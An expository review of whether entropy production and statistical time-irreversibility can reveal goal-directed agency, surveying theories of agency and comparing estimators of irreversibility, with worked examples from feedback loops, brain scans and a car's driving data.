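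So a record of x alone looks like that of a ball in a bowl, at least if the bowl may contain a fluid with memory. This is a serious weakness for a detector, because the regulated variable is often the easiest one to record. A doctor, for example, measures a patient's temperature without measuring every signal that controls it. If the fluctuations are Gaussian, the irreversibility of that record is zero however hard the body works, and the bumped ball would score higher even though it maintains nothing.

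Non-Gaussian variables can also hide irreversibility. Many regulators, such as thermostats, produce an on/off record. *Irreversibility of symbolic time series* (2023) proves that the statistics of one, two or three successive values are not enough to determine whether such a binary record is irreversible. Longer sequences may not help either. The logistic map, a simple chaotic process, is strongly irreversible, but a standard method of reducing its values to symbols produces a fully reversible record.

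In other cases the energy use doesn't show up in the recorded variable. Dabelow and Eichhorn (2025), in *Thermodynamic nature of irreversibility in active matter*, simulated thousands of self-propelled particles that repel one another but can crowd into dense clusters. Particles inside a cluster can hardly move, so their paths look nearly the same forwards and backwards, even though they are still propelling themselves. Almost all the measured irreversibility came from the freely moving particles outside.

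### What one variable can still reveal

A test from Di Terlizzi can detect driving from a record of one variable even if the record is Gaussian. This does not contradict the results for single variables, because the test also assumes that the system has no inertia and that each variable has its own independent noise. Under these assumptions, the physical entropy production rate of the whole system is at least the negative of the curvature of a variable's autocovariance at very short delays, divided by the strength of the noise.

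For x in the feedback loop, this bound is (D − 1)/2 nats per unit time. At D = 10 it is 4.5, a large part of the true value of 6.05. At D = 0.1 it is negative, so it is uninformative. The bound also equals twice the amount by which the loop increases the variance of x, so in this model the test detects the regulator from x only if the regulator makes x more variable. Recording the inhibitor instead would reverse the results, giving a bound of 4.5 at D = 0.1 and no useful bound at D = 10.

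The same problem has occurred with real data. In earlier measurements of flickering red blood cells, the one observable variable was Gaussian and the bound was negative. Di Terlizzi and coworkers had to assume a specific model of the cell to estimate how much entropy it produced.

Di Terlizzi also argues that whenever the bound is negative, some pair of variables at equilibrium could have produced the same record. This holds for many couplings, but not for the negative feedback loop. In an equilibrium system without inertia, a variable's autocorrelation can only decay towards zero. At D = 0.1, the autocorrelation of x becomes negative after about 1.3 time units and reaches about −0.09, because the delayed correction overshoots. An observer who knew that the system had no inertia could infer from the overshoot that something was driving it.

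However, a heavy ball in a bowl also overshoots. The inference therefore depends on what the observer knows about the system, as Netz's result implies it must, and not on an arrow of time in the record. It shows only that the system is out of equilibrium, not that it has a goal.

The observer can also get around the problem with more data, by recording a second variable, applying a small force, or comparing records made under different conditions. In their 2024 review, Lucente and colleagues simulated a gyrator twice, with one bath at a different temperature each time. They recovered its full irreversibility from the first variable alone, even though neither record showed any by itself. This method works only if the change in conditions affects the noise but not the couplings.

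### Relaxation that looks like maintenance

All these calculations assume a steady state. A passive system that is still settling can look irreversible, as the spreading ink does, and the effect can be large. For example, if x has no inhibitor and starts about five standard deviations above its usual level, with the usual spread around that starting point, it relaxes to zero within a few time units. Its record is reversible only after that.

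Comparing a collection of such records with their reversals gives a total of 25 nats, almost all of it from the first few time units. An analyst who divided this total by a record length of 10 would report 2.5 nats per unit time, more than the feedback loop produces at D = 1. With a record length of 100, the analyst would report 0.25. A steady current's irreversibility per unit time wouldn't fall as the records got longer, so comparing records of different lengths, or discarding the early part, can reveal the mistake.

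The physical entropy production in this example is 12.5 times Boltzmann's constant, half the statistical figure. The usual lower bound on physical entropy production can therefore fail away from steady state.

Drift causes a related problem. *Time reversibility from visibility graphs of non-stationary processes* (2015) points out that any process whose statistics change over time is irreversible by definition. This includes an unbiased random walk, because its spread keeps growing, even though a viewer could not tell which end of a single walk came first. An analyst who assumes a steady state may therefore measure high irreversibility in a system that is only wandering, and has to check that the statistics are stable before interpreting the result.

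## What do theories of agency predict about entropy production?

Theories of agency disagree about whether goal-directedness should raise entropy production, lower it or leave it unchanged. Some of the disagreement is about which quantity they mean, because two other quantities have similar names. One is the entropy of a system, or the spread of its possible states, which can fall while the system and its surroundings together produce entropy, as when water freezes. The other is the entropy rate of a record, which measures how unpredictable the next observation is, given all the earlier ones.

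### Many starting points, one end

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, predicts that a goal-directed agent's own entropy falls, because many initial states lead to one final state, or to a few. A self-driving car, for example, can start anywhere in a city and still reach the same car park, so the spread of its possible states shrinks. Samengo also argues the converse, that whenever a system's entropy falls, an observer can ascribe a goal to it, namely the narrow set of states where it ends up. The observer has to see the car arrive from varied starting points and through varied traffic, because a single trip does not show the fall in entropy.

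The basic laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting point must end up outside the system. Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that works a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Once all N molecules are on the left, the entropy of the gas has fallen by N bits, and the demon's memory holds the missing information. An observer who counts only the gas as the system can say that its goal is to shrink, but one who includes the demon finds no change in entropy and so no goal to ascribe.

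A single run of this kind need not produce any entropy if the demon starts with a blank memory and works slowly. But if the gas spreads out again, and the demon gathers it and then clears its memory, each cycle releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat per molecule at room temperature. Samengo concludes that any system that keeps reaching its goal needs something like a metabolism, which takes in order and gets rid of disorder.

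A goal-directed system whose end states were as varied as its starting states would count against the prediction. A croupier who shuffles a new deck seems to be one, since the cards go from a single order to any of about 10^68. Samengo could reply that the observer has picked the wrong variables, and that the real end state is a croupier who has finished shuffling. But if observers may always redefine the system, it is hard to see what measurement could refute the theory. The converse claim, that any system that loses entropy is goal-directed, is too broad, because a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any side also loses entropy. Samengo accepts that people see a goal in such systems only when the source of the order is hidden or too complicated to model.

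In *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), the observer does not choose the boundary. A pattern is an agent only if the mechanism that corrects disturbances lies inside it, so the gas would not qualify. In macroscopic systems, this mechanism produces the same outcome from many different disturbances, which loses information and therefore requires energy. An isolated atom persists without this energy use because nothing has to regulate it. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) similarly defines a system's viability as its negative entropy, and both lowering entropy and acquiring information require thermodynamic resources. On either account, physical entropy production should be positive, and a macroscopic agent that regulated itself without producing entropy would be a counterexample.

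### The price of a choice

Agents can affect the future but not the past, although the laws that govern their parts work equally well in both directions of time. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) argues that only the growth of entropy from a low-entropy past can explain this. In his account, an agent is a system whose description leaves out some of its physical causes. Under that description, one past can lead to several futures, and the agent appears to choose among them.

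In Rovelli's model of a choice, the agent is a hot body that occasionally touches a colder world made of N weakly connected parts. Each contact passes a little heat to one part, which stays warmer than the rest for a while. All the parts had the same energy before the contact, so the contact has selected one of N alternatives and created log2(N) bits of information. Rovelli argues that the entropy must grow by at least as much.

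If the agent is at 310 kelvin and the world is at 300, a choice between two alternatives requires a transfer of at least 9 × 10^-20 joules of heat. The required heat increases as the two temperatures get closer, and at equal temperatures no choice is possible.

Each choice among N options is predicted to produce at least ln(N) nats of physical entropy. A choice that left a clear mark on the world and produced less would refute this bound. Nobody is likely to find one in an animal, because a human brain uses about 20 watts, enough each second for nearly 10^22 binary choices at the minimum energy per choice. Entropy production is a condition for agency in this broad sense, but many things without goals also meet it. The hot body has no preference about which part it warms, and Rovelli notes that, for a gas under compression, the wind is as much an agent as a person pushing a piston.

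### Maximum entropy production and the participation criterion

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami (2024), in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, propose a test for theories of this kind, which they call the participation criterion. It must be possible in principle to distinguish, by measurement, behavior directed at an end from behavior that isn't, and physiology must not already explain the difference in full. If Sid climbs a hill and the activity of his neurons completely accounts for the climb, they argue, then his wanting to climb it has no effect of its own.

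Any detector of goals has to meet the first requirement, but the second is much more contentious. Many philosophers would answer that Sid's wanting to climb simply is some of that neural activity. The second requirement would also disqualify every measure based on feedback, since the equations of a feedback loop fully explain its irreversibility.

According to Rod Swenson's law of maximum entropy production, a system takes whichever available path produces entropy fastest, given its constraints. Swenson uses the law to explain why organized flows form. For example, water in a heated pan starts to circulate because convection carries heat faster than conduction does. He extends the same reasoning to living things, so the law predicts that their entropy production is positive and as high as their constraints allow.

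Froese and colleagues object that the law gives every such flow the same goal, maximizing entropy production. It therefore cannot distinguish an organism from a convection cell, and it fails the criterion. They also point out that an organism that released its energy as fast as possible would soon reach equilibrium with its surroundings and die. Swenson accepts that living things forgo the fastest local path and use stored energy and information to reach more distant sources. But a physical law has no foresight, so a larger gain later cannot explain why a system takes a slower path now.

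A system that settled into one steady state when another with higher entropy production was available would count against the law. The evidence that Froese and colleagues cite is mixed. In some simulations of systems with several stable states, the system settles into the state with the highest entropy production, but there are counterexamples, including one in two-dimensional convection. A hibernating animal seems to be another counterexample because it survives by cutting its entropy production. A defender of the law could say that the animal's hormones are among the constraints on the maximum. There is no agreed way to decide which boundary and timescale the maximum applies to.

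### Noise as a sign of purpose

In irruption theory, Froese and colleagues assume that motivations affect the body, that no measurement can show how, and that the body's physical state does not fully determine behavior. They infer that a goal should show up as extra unpredictability in physiology, which the organism then amplifies and channels into suitable behavior.

It is unclear whether goals increase or decrease entropy production. The abstract of the 2024 paper predicts that goals speed it up, but the paper later describes their main thermodynamic effect as inhibition. In this account, noise wastes energy sources or makes the body's work cycles less efficient, which slows dissipation and would have helped early organisms stay alive. A related text, *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, uses the entropy rate instead of entropy production. Both texts cite broken detailed balance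 in human brain activity as a good fit with the theory.

It cannot fit both equally well, because the entropy rate and statistical irreversibility can move in opposite directions. For a three-state ring, both are easy to calculate for each jump:

| Share of jumps that go forwards | Entropy rate (bits per jump) | Statistical irreversibility (bits per jump) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
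| 9/10 | 0.47 | 2.54 |

The ring is most unpredictable when it is reversible, so broken detailed balance is evidence of irreversibility but does not by itself show that anything has become less predictable. Extra noise can either lower or raise irreversibility. In the feedback loop between a chemical and its inhibitor, increasing the noise in the inhibitor first lowers irreversibility and then raises it.

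An experimenter could test the entropy-rate version by comparing the same movement made with and without a goal. The version would fail if the goal did not make the movement less predictable, but a rise in unpredictability would be only weak support, because any unmeasured physical cause could produce it. The version about entropy production is harder to test, even if it specifies whether production rises or falls. An organism's total entropy production includes what perception, muscle control and metabolism produce, and it is difficult to work out how much of a change comes from the behavior in question.

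### Systems that maintain themselves

Miguel Aguilera and Xabier Barandiaran's 2024 model of autonomous agency distinguishes an organism, which spends energy preserving the conditions it depends on, from a candle flame, which burns through the fuel that keeps it going. The model is based on stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of small fluctuating systems. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) describes sustained entropy production as the signature of the model's self-maintaining state. On this description, the model predicts positive entropy production for as long as a system maintains itself, so a system that maintained itself without producing entropy would be evidence against the model.

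Hamidi and Deacon object that the model assumes what it ought to explain. Its dissipation helps maintain the system only because the modelers supplied a "charger" and a geometry that guarantee that it does. The system makes neither, just as the water on a water slide does not make the pump. If this is right, the entropy production could be the same whether a system had built its charger or received it from outside. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by damaging the charger to see whether the system repairs it, but not from a recording of normal operation.

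Their alternative is Terrence Deacon's autogen, a hypothetical chemical system somewhat like a virus. Its catalysts help produce one another, and the same reactions supply molecules that assemble into a shell around them. The shell keeps the catalysts together. If the shell breaks, catalysis resumes and rebuilds it, so the system produces its own constraint.

The sources disagree about what an autogen does when it needs no repair. Hamidi and Deacon equate the autogen at rest with the state of sustained entropy production. Froese and colleagues say it is inert and stops dissipating altogether, and they quote an earlier paper by Deacon that calls the target state "relatively inert". If Froese and colleagues are right, an autogen produces entropy in bursts while it repairs itself and almost none in between. A recording made between repairs would then not detect the self-maintenance, as it might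 not in a dormant bacterial spore.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle concerns things that stay distinct from their surroundings. It describes their internal states as inferring what is outside and their actions as keeping them in their characteristic states. Both processes minimize variational free energy, a statistical quantity that is high when sensory states are surprising. *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit* (Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith, 2024) distinguishes this quantity from the electrical or chemical energy an agent uses. A system that minimizes variational free energy therefore does not necessarily minimize entropy production.

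Da Costa treats the steady state as the agent's preferences and splits the average motion within it into two parts. One part moves towards more probable states, and the other circulates among equally probable states. The statistical irreversibility comes entirely from the circulation, and equals the average of the squared circulating velocity divided by the strength of the noise. If the circulation pushes in a direction with no noise, the irreversibility is infinite, because the system could never follow the reversed path.

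Circulation can be useful to a regulator because it can speed up recovery from a disturbance. Take a trap ten times slower to correct errors in y than in x, and add circulation of strength q:

dx = −(x + 0.1 q y) dt + noise of strength 1

dy = −(0.1 y − q x) dt + noise of strength 1

Whatever the value of q, the steady state has a variance of 1 in x and 10 in y. The irreversibility is 1.1 q² nats per unit time, and the speed of recovery follows from the same equations:

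| Circulation (q) | Rate of the slowest part of recovery | Irreversibility (nats per unit time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 110 |

Some circulation makes recovery more than five times faster, because it carries errors in y over to x, where the trap corrects them quickly. Adding more circulation beyond that increases irreversibility without speeding up recovery further. Da Costa makes the same observation about algorithms that draw random samples from a distribution. Irreversible ones can converge faster, but increasing entropy production alone does not make them optimal.

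All four rows have the same steady state, and so the same preferences. The theory allows any amount of circulation, including none, so it predicts no particular sign, and no measured value could count against it. Da Costa says the principle is not falsifiable as a piece of mathematics, although a specific model of a specific organism can be wrong. For example, a model that attributes fast recovery to circulation would be wrong if a complete record showed no irreversibility and the organism still recovered just as fast.

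The principle also may not apply to software. According to *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), a free-energy objective governs an agent in the relevant sense only if the agent's thermodynamics directly implement its thinking, which is not true of a digital simulation. If so, we could not infer a program's goals from the heat of the chip running it. We could still measure the statistical irreversibility of the program's behavior, but this version of the principle would give us no reason to do so.

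### Easier to predict than to retrodict

One informal proposal is that agents are processes that are easier to predict than to retrodict (to infer the past from the future). The usual example of such a process is a glass falling off a table. It is easy to predict that the glass will shatter, but hard to work out from the splinters how it fell.

The entropy rate cannot measure this difference. At steady state, a sequence of observations contains the same amount of information read forward or backward, so the average uncertainty per step is also the same. Excess entropy is the same in both directions too, because it is the information that the past and future share.

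Predicting the future and inferring the past can require different amounts of memory. Computational mechanics, a branch of information theory, groups together all pasts that lead to the same predictions. The entropy of these groups is the forward statistical complexity, which is the least information an ideal predictor must store. Grouping futures by what they imply about the past gives the reverse statistical complexity.

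In one random sequence of the letters A, B and C, the letter after A or B is A with probability 1/4, B with 1/2 and C with 1/4. After C, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Predicting the next letter and retrodicting the previous one both leave an uncertainty of 1.5 bits per letter, but they require different amounts of memory. A predictor only has to remember whether the last letter was C, which takes 0.81 bits on average. A retrodictor needs 1.55 bits because it has to know exactly which letter came next, since each one implies different odds for the letter before it.

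A process with different complexities forwards and backwards must be irreversible, since a reversible process has the same statistics in both directions. But an irreversible process can have equal complexities. The three-state ring needs 1.58 bits of memory in either direction, even when biased jumps make it irreversible. Reversing the sequence of letters swaps the two complexities, which flips the sign of their difference, but leaves the irreversibility at 0.094 bits per letter.

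As a test for agents, this measure would correctly exclude the ring, but it would also admit the letters and the falling glass, neither of which has a goal. It is also unclear whether goal-directed systems should pass. If every starting point leads to the same end, as in Samengo's account, the end contains no information about the start. The best retrodictor can only guess, which takes no memory. Retrodiction would then often fail, but the reverse complexity might still be low. A clearly goal-directed system whose reverse complexity was no higher than its forward complexity would count against the proposal.

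### When every preferred state counts

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that agency loses its meaning if any system with a preferred state counts as an agent. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behavior, but a thermostat's standard of success comes from the person who set it, while a cell's comes from its need to keep itself going. They similarly object that accounts based on free energy can describe pendulums, power grids and candles as well as organisms.

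They therefore separate goal-directedness from agency. A goal-directed system maintains the conditions it needs to survive. An agent also anticipates what may happen and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. Entropy production would be a poor guide to either property, since flames and cells both produce a lot of it. A better test would be whether the system rebuilds the structures that keep it going and whether it acts before a disturbance arrives.

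The origin of a goal matters less if the aim is to detect AI systems that pursue one. Hamidi and Deacon say that a reinforcement-learning agent can hardly have agency of its own, because its standards come from the engineers who defined the reward it learns to maximize. It may still pursue its objective persistently and under changed conditions, which is enough for goal-directedness in the behavioral sense.

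## How is irreversibility estimated, and do the estimates agree?

Theories of agency make different predictions about entropy production, and testing them requires calculating a number from a recording. Statistical irreversibility is defined over every possible trajectory, but a recording covers only one stretch of behavior, in a few variables, sampled at intervals. Estimators therefore replace whole trajectories with something an analyst can count or average. Most estimate statistical irreversibility, while a few put a lower bound on physical entropy production without measuring statistical irreversibility.

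### Lost detail and added noise

Recording a system in less detail lowers the true irreversibility of the record. Suppose a system can go from state A to state B by two routes. Per unit time, it makes 4 jumps forward and 1 back on the upper route, and 2 forward and 1 back on the lower. An observer who records the route gets (4 − 1) × log2(4) + (2 − 1) × log2(2) = 7 bits per unit time from these jumps. An observer who doesn't record it sees only 6 jumps forward and 2 back, and gets (6 − 2) × log2(3) = 6.3 bits. If the lower route carried 1 jump forward and 4 back, recording the route would give 12 bits, but ignoring it would give zero because the totals would be 5 jumps each way.

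*Universal bounds on entropy production from fluctuating coarse-grained trajectories* (Seifert, 2025) uses the log-sum inequality to prove that grouping states cannot raise the entropy production. Grouping pools the jumps between groups, and the inequality implies that pooling jumps can never raise the total. Grouping also discards the jumps inside each group, whose contribution is never negative.

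Sampling at intervals loses detail too. The three-state ring with forward rate 2 and backward rate 1 has an irreversibility of 1 bit per unit time if the observer sees every jump. With sampling, less remains:

| Time between samples | Average number of jumps between samples | Irreversibility of the sampled record (bits per unit time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.025 |
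| 1 | 3 | 0.0004 |

Finite data, by contrast, bias the estimate upward. If the ring's two rates were equal, its true irreversibility would be zero, but any finite record would contain a few more jumps in one direction than the other by chance. The Schnakenberg formula gives a positive value whichever direction has more jumps, so these errors do not average out. For this ring, they add about 2 nats to the total for the whole record, regardless of its length.

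For k clusters with jumps between every pair, the errors add about (k − 1) × (k − 2) nats, provided every kind of jump is common and the system has no memory beyond its current cluster. With 8 clusters this is 42 nats, or 61 bits. A 1,000-second recording of a reversible system would appear to have an irreversibility of 0.06 bits per second, which is its noise floor. Going from 8 clusters to 16 would detect more of any real irreversibility but multiply the floor by five.

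### Counting transitions

The simplest estimator groups similar readings into clusters and counts the transitions between them. Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2020), in *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, used it on scans that tracked 100 brain regions in 590 people. They divided the data into two clusters, then repeatedly split one cluster, typically the one with the widest spread. Because each split only subdivides an existing cluster, the estimate could only rise towards the true value with unlimited data. They put the frequency of each transition into the Schnakenberg formula and divided the result by the 0.72 seconds between readings.

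Limited data restricts how finely the states can be split, because the formula gives infinity if a transition appears in the data but its reverse does not. Lynn and colleagues therefore used 8 clusters, the largest number for which every possible transition occurred at least once in every task.

The method assumes that the next cluster depends only on the current one, which is usually untrue once states are grouped. The estimate then misses any irreversibility that appears only in longer sequences. To address this, Roldán and Parrondo compare the frequencies of longer sequences with those of their reversals, and lengthen the sequences until each extra step adds the same amount of irreversibility. But 8 clusters allow 64 ordered pairs, 512 triples and 4,096 sequences of four, so there are soon too few data to estimate how often each sequence occurs.

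*A method for calculating entropy production without knowing transition rates* (2026) shows that if the system has no such memory, the order of the visited states is enough to calculate entropy production, without transition rates or waiting times.

### Measuring distances

Clustering discards the differences between readings in the same cluster. Nearest-neighbor estimators avoid this by using distances between points, where each point combines a reading with the next one. For a record of a car's speed and engine revolutions, each point has four coordinates: speed now, revolutions now, speed next and revolutions next. Swapping "now" and "next" gives the points of the reversed record.

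For each forward point, the analyst measures the distances to the nearest other forward point and to the nearest reversed point. Points lie closer together where the probability is higher, so the ratio of the two distances indicates how much likelier the observed step is than its reverse. In four dimensions, a reversed point twice as far away as the forward neighbor indicates that the density of reversed points is 2^4 = 16 times lower, which contributes log2(16) = 4 bits. Averaging the contributions over all points and dividing by the sampling interval gives a rate.

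*Experimentally accessible measurement of irreversibility in stochastic systems by categorizing single-molecule displacements* (2025) applies this idea to the movements of single molecules, and its estimates are typically too low. Using, say, the fifth-nearest neighbor instead of the nearest makes the estimates less variable. The method assumes that the density is roughly constant out to that neighbor. This assumption fails when points are sparse, and they get sparser with every variable or time step the analyst adds.

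### Looking for leads and lags

If a system's fluctuations are Gaussian, any arrow of time must show in the correlations between its variables. Seara, Machta and Murrell (2019), in *Irreversibility in dynamical phases and transitions*, derived a formula that uses these correlations one frequency at a time. The analyst breaks each variable down into oscillations and checks whether one variable tends to lead another. For two variables, the formula reduces to:

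E(ω) = 2 × (Im C12)² / (C11 × C22 − |C12|²)

C11 and C22 measure how strongly the two variables fluctuate at angular frequency ω. C12 measures how their fluctuations are related, and its imaginary part, Im C12, is zero if neither variable leads the other. Integrating E(ω) over all positive and negative frequencies and dividing by 2π gives the statistical irreversibility in nats per unit time.

For the feedback loop between a chemical and its inhibitor, with equal noise in both, E(ω) is 8ω²/(ω⁴ + 4). It integrates to 2 nats per unit time, which matches the value from the loop's equations. E(ω) is largest for oscillations with a period of about 4.4 time units, so the formula gives both the amount of irreversibility and the time scale at which it occurs.

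For a non-Gaussian system, the formula gives a lower bound because it uses only correlations between pairs of readings. For a single variable, it always gives zero. Seara and colleagues tested it on the Brusselator, a strongly nonlinear model of an oscillating chemical reaction. Their estimate was close to the entropy production of the observable dynamics. It was far below the physical total because two different reactions changed the numbers of molecules in the same way, so they could not be told apart in the record.

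Noise creates spurious leads and lags, which add an average of M(M − 1)/2 to E at each frequency for a single recording of M variables. Averaging over neighboring frequencies makes the estimate less variable, but too much averaging flattens real peaks and lowers the estimate.

### Steady currents

The thermodynamic uncertainty relation gives a lower bound on physical entropy production from the steadiness of a current. A current here is any count that changes sign when the film runs backward, such as the net number of turns around a loop. If N is the net count over a time T, then in nats per unit time:

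physical entropy production rate ≥ 2 × (mean of N)² / (T × variance of N)

For the ring, the number of forward jumps minus backward jumps in time T has mean T and variance 3T, so the bound is 2/3 nat, or 0.96 bits, per unit time. This is close to the true value of 1 bit, but the bound gets looser as the driving gets stronger. With a forward rate of 100 and a backward rate of 1, it is only 43% of the true entropy production.

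The relation needs no detailed model of the system, but it assumes that, at some level of description, the system makes memoryless jumps or moves without inertia. Seifert notes that systems with inertia can violate the relation. An analyst with only one recording has to cut it into pieces to estimate the variance, and a few short pieces give a poor estimate.

### Waiting times

The timing of events can reveal driving when no current is visible. Fu and colleagues give the example of a metronome recorded only as left or right of center. It must cross the center equally often in both directions, so counting transitions gives an estimate of zero. But a memoryless system at equilibrium cannot keep such regular time, because short waits between crossings are always more likely than longer ones, however many hidden states the system has. Skinner and Dunkel, whose method Fu and colleagues describe,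 search the models that reproduce the observed waits for the one with the lowest entropy production.

An observer who sees only a few kinds of transition, but knows their direction, can sometimes recover the full entropy production. Suppose an observer of the ring sees only the jumps between A and B. After a forward jump, the next visible jump is also forward with probability 8/15. After a backward jump, the next is also backward with probability 1/15. The ratio of these probabilities is 8, so each full turn produces log2(8) = 3 bits. The ring makes a net third of a turn per unit time, so the observer recovers the full 1 bit per unit time. An observer who confuses B with C measures zero, despite seeing far more of the ring's movements. In a system with several loops, the observer needs to see at least one link from each independent loop to recover the full amount.

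Physicists had conjectured that the bound from waiting times between visible transitions is never worse than the one from the uncertainty relation. *Waiting-time based entropy estimators in continuous space without Markovian events* (2026) cites counterexamples that Gu published the same year.

Waiting times can also make a reversible system look irreversible. *Perspective* explains how this happens with milestones, which are points a system has to reach before its label changes. Suppose a particle at equilibrium moves along a line past milestones A, B and C, and the trip between A and B is slow but the trip between B and C is quick. Once the particle reaches B, its label stays at B until it reaches another milestone. The time under label B therefore includes the quick trip when the particle travels from A to C, and the slow trip when it travels from C to A.

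Reversing a record of the trip from A to C therefore produces a trip from C to A with too short a stay at B. An estimator that uses waiting times will give a positive value, even though the particle's motion is reversible. The coarse-graining inequality does not apply, because reversing the motion and then labelling it gives a different record from labelling it and then reversing the labels. Instruments with thresholds or blind spots can have the same effect, and an analyst usually has no way to test for it. The safest remedy is to ignore the waiting times and use only the order of the landmarks.

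### Learned estimators

Another approach is to train a neural network to distinguish forward recordings from backward ones. Meng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning the arrow of time in solid-state spins*, did this with ten quantum bits in a diamond, as heat flowed from hotter bits to a colder one. They collected 45,000 forward runs and as many backward ones, made by running the process in reverse and then reversing the order of the results. The network identified the direction of new runs with about 92% accuracy. When they retrained it on simulated runs without the intermediate measurements that make the process irreversible, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

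The network's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between forward and backward runs. If the network is right 92% of the time in both directions, the divergence is at least about 3 bits per run. An ideal network would give the exact figure, because its odds that a recording runs forward would equal the ratio of the recording's probabilities in the two directions. The diamond experiment, however, concerns a one-off flow of heat rather than a steady state.

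Aguilera, Ito and Kolchinsky (2025), in *Inferring entropy production in many-body systems using nonequilibrium maximum entropy*, use a weighted sum instead of a network. The analyst chooses a list of quantities g, such as correlations between parts of the system at successive times, and looks for the weights θ that maximize:

θ · (average of g in forward records) − ln(average of exp(θ · g) in reversed records)

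With exact averages, every choice of weights gives a lower bound on the irreversibility. For a single jump of the ring, let g be +1 if the jump is forward and −1 if it is backward. The best weight is ln 2, the evidence each forward jump provides, and it gives the highest lower bound, 1/3 bit, which equals the exact irreversibility per jump.

The method suits systems with many parts. For 1,000 magnetic spins, each up or down at two successive times, it uses a million weights, while a direct calculation would need more than 2^1000 probabilities. The method misses any irreversibility that the averages of the chosen quantities do not capture. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network could capture more, but the network would be harder to train.

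With this many weights, the function can overfit chance patterns in a particular recording and so indicate irreversibility that isn't there. Aguilera and colleagues therefore fit the weights on one part of the data, use a second part to decide when to stop fitting, and calculate the estimate on a third.

### Correcting for the noise floor

Analysts who count transitions usually measure the noise floor by shuffling the readings. This destroys any arrow of time, so any irreversibility they still measure is noise. Lynn and colleagues estimated the floor by drawing individual readings at random, and got error bars by drawing pairs of successive readings, which preserves the direction of each transition. They tested whether their estimates exceeded this floor, rather than zero. They used only the first 176 readings of each scan so that every task had the same amount of data.

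Lynn and colleagues rejected one common randomization method, which scrambles the phases of a record's oscillations, because it keeps much of the record's structure in time. Shuffling removes too much, since it destroys a record's persistence along with its direction. A real system may move only between neighboring clusters, while its shuffled record jumps between all of them and has more chances to form spurious loops. With many separate recordings, a better control is to toss a coin for each one and reverse it on heads. The resulting collection has no arrow of time on average, and each recording keeps its persistence.

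It also helps to repeat the estimate at several time scales, because a peak in irreversibility that matches a known process is harder to dismiss as noise. *Dissipative timescales from coarse-graining irreversibility* (2023) describes an experiment on starfish egg cells in which the observed irreversibility peaked at a time scale that matched the rate at which molecular motors use ATP.

According to *Thermodynamic inference from noisy single-molecule time series* (2026), measurement errors sometimes make estimates of entropy production most accurate at an intermediate time resolution, and in other cases the estimates improve as the resolution gets coarser. Fitting a model that includes the hidden states can improve the estimates further, but a wrong model may overestimate the entropy production, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

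### Choosing the groups

Grouping states loses irreversibility, so Yu, Leighton and Lynn (2025), in *Coarse-graining dynamics to maximize irreversibility*, look for groupings that lose as little as possible. They start with every state separate, merge the two that lose the least irreversibility when combined, and repeat.

One example is kinesin, a molecule that carries cargo along fibers in cells. In a model with four states in a loop, merging two neighboring states keeps the loop, while merging two opposite states destroys it and reduces the irreversibility to zero. In a more detailed model with six states, the best four-state description keeps all of the irreversibility and the best three-state description keeps 83%. For a Brusselator with 12,800 states, the method cuts the cycle into slices and keeps orders of magnitude more irreversibility than dividing the states into square blocks does.

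In recordings of 1,485 neurons from a mouse running along a virtual track, the method grouped many of the neurons by the places where they fire, without any information about the mouse's position. This makes it a promising way to find the variables in which a system's activity is organized. Those variables need not be related to a goal, since the same method applied to a water slide would pick out the circulating water. Searching for high irreversibility also favors groupings that look irreversible by chance, so an analyst should choose the groups on one part of the data and measure their irreversibility on another.

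*Random Coarse-Graining with Applications to Measuring Irreversibility* (Bao, Ohga and Ito, 2026) allows a state to belong to several groups, each with some probability. This also describes an instrument that sometimes misreads the state. If each reading of a uniform four-state ring has a probability ε of being one place off, the observer can recover a fraction (1 − ε)² + ε² of the entropy production, which is 82% for an error rate of 10%. Bao and colleagues prove that random errors of this kind can only lower the measured entropy production.

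The same mathematics gives an estimator for systems of many particles that does not require tracking each one. The analyst divides a video into boxes, counts the particles in each, and checks whether high counts in one box precede high counts in another more often than they follow them. In simulations of interacting particles under periodic driving, the estimate captured a significant fraction of the physical entropy production.

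### Six estimates for one car

Researchers rarely apply several estimators to the same data. Fu and colleagues did so with their Subaru data and, in keeping with the paper's April Fools' framing, declared their own new estimator the best. A device in the car's diagnostic port had recorded speed and engine revolutions about every 140 milliseconds, giving 134,600 readings over the 324 minutes.

| Estimator | Result (bits per second) |
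|---|---|
| Thermodynamic uncertainty relation | 0.02 |
| Transitions between clusters | 0.03 |
| Nearest neighbors: count of reversed points within the distance to a forward neighbor | 0.05 |
| Nearest neighbors: ratio of distances | 0.5 |
| Gaussian spectral formula | 0.5 |
| Nearest neighbors: counts of forward and reversed points within a shared distance | 0.8 |

All six results are clearly above zero, which indicates that the car is irreversible, but they differ by a factor of 40. Even the three nearest-neighbor estimates, which use the same pairs of readings, differ by a factor of 16. Subtracting the noise floor made the results less sensitive to settings such as the number of clusters, but it did not make the methods agree. Fu and colleagues took 0.5 bits per second as a rough consensus.

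Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, because clustering reduces the range of speeds and revolutions to a handful of states, and the uncertainty relation bounds physical entropy production instead of estimating the statistic. The higher figures are also provisional. When Fu and colleagues extended two of the nearest-neighbor estimators from pairs of readings to longer sequences, the results rose almost in proportion to sequence length, up to the longest sequences they could calculate. They infer that most of the car's physics happens over times much longer than 140 milliseconds.

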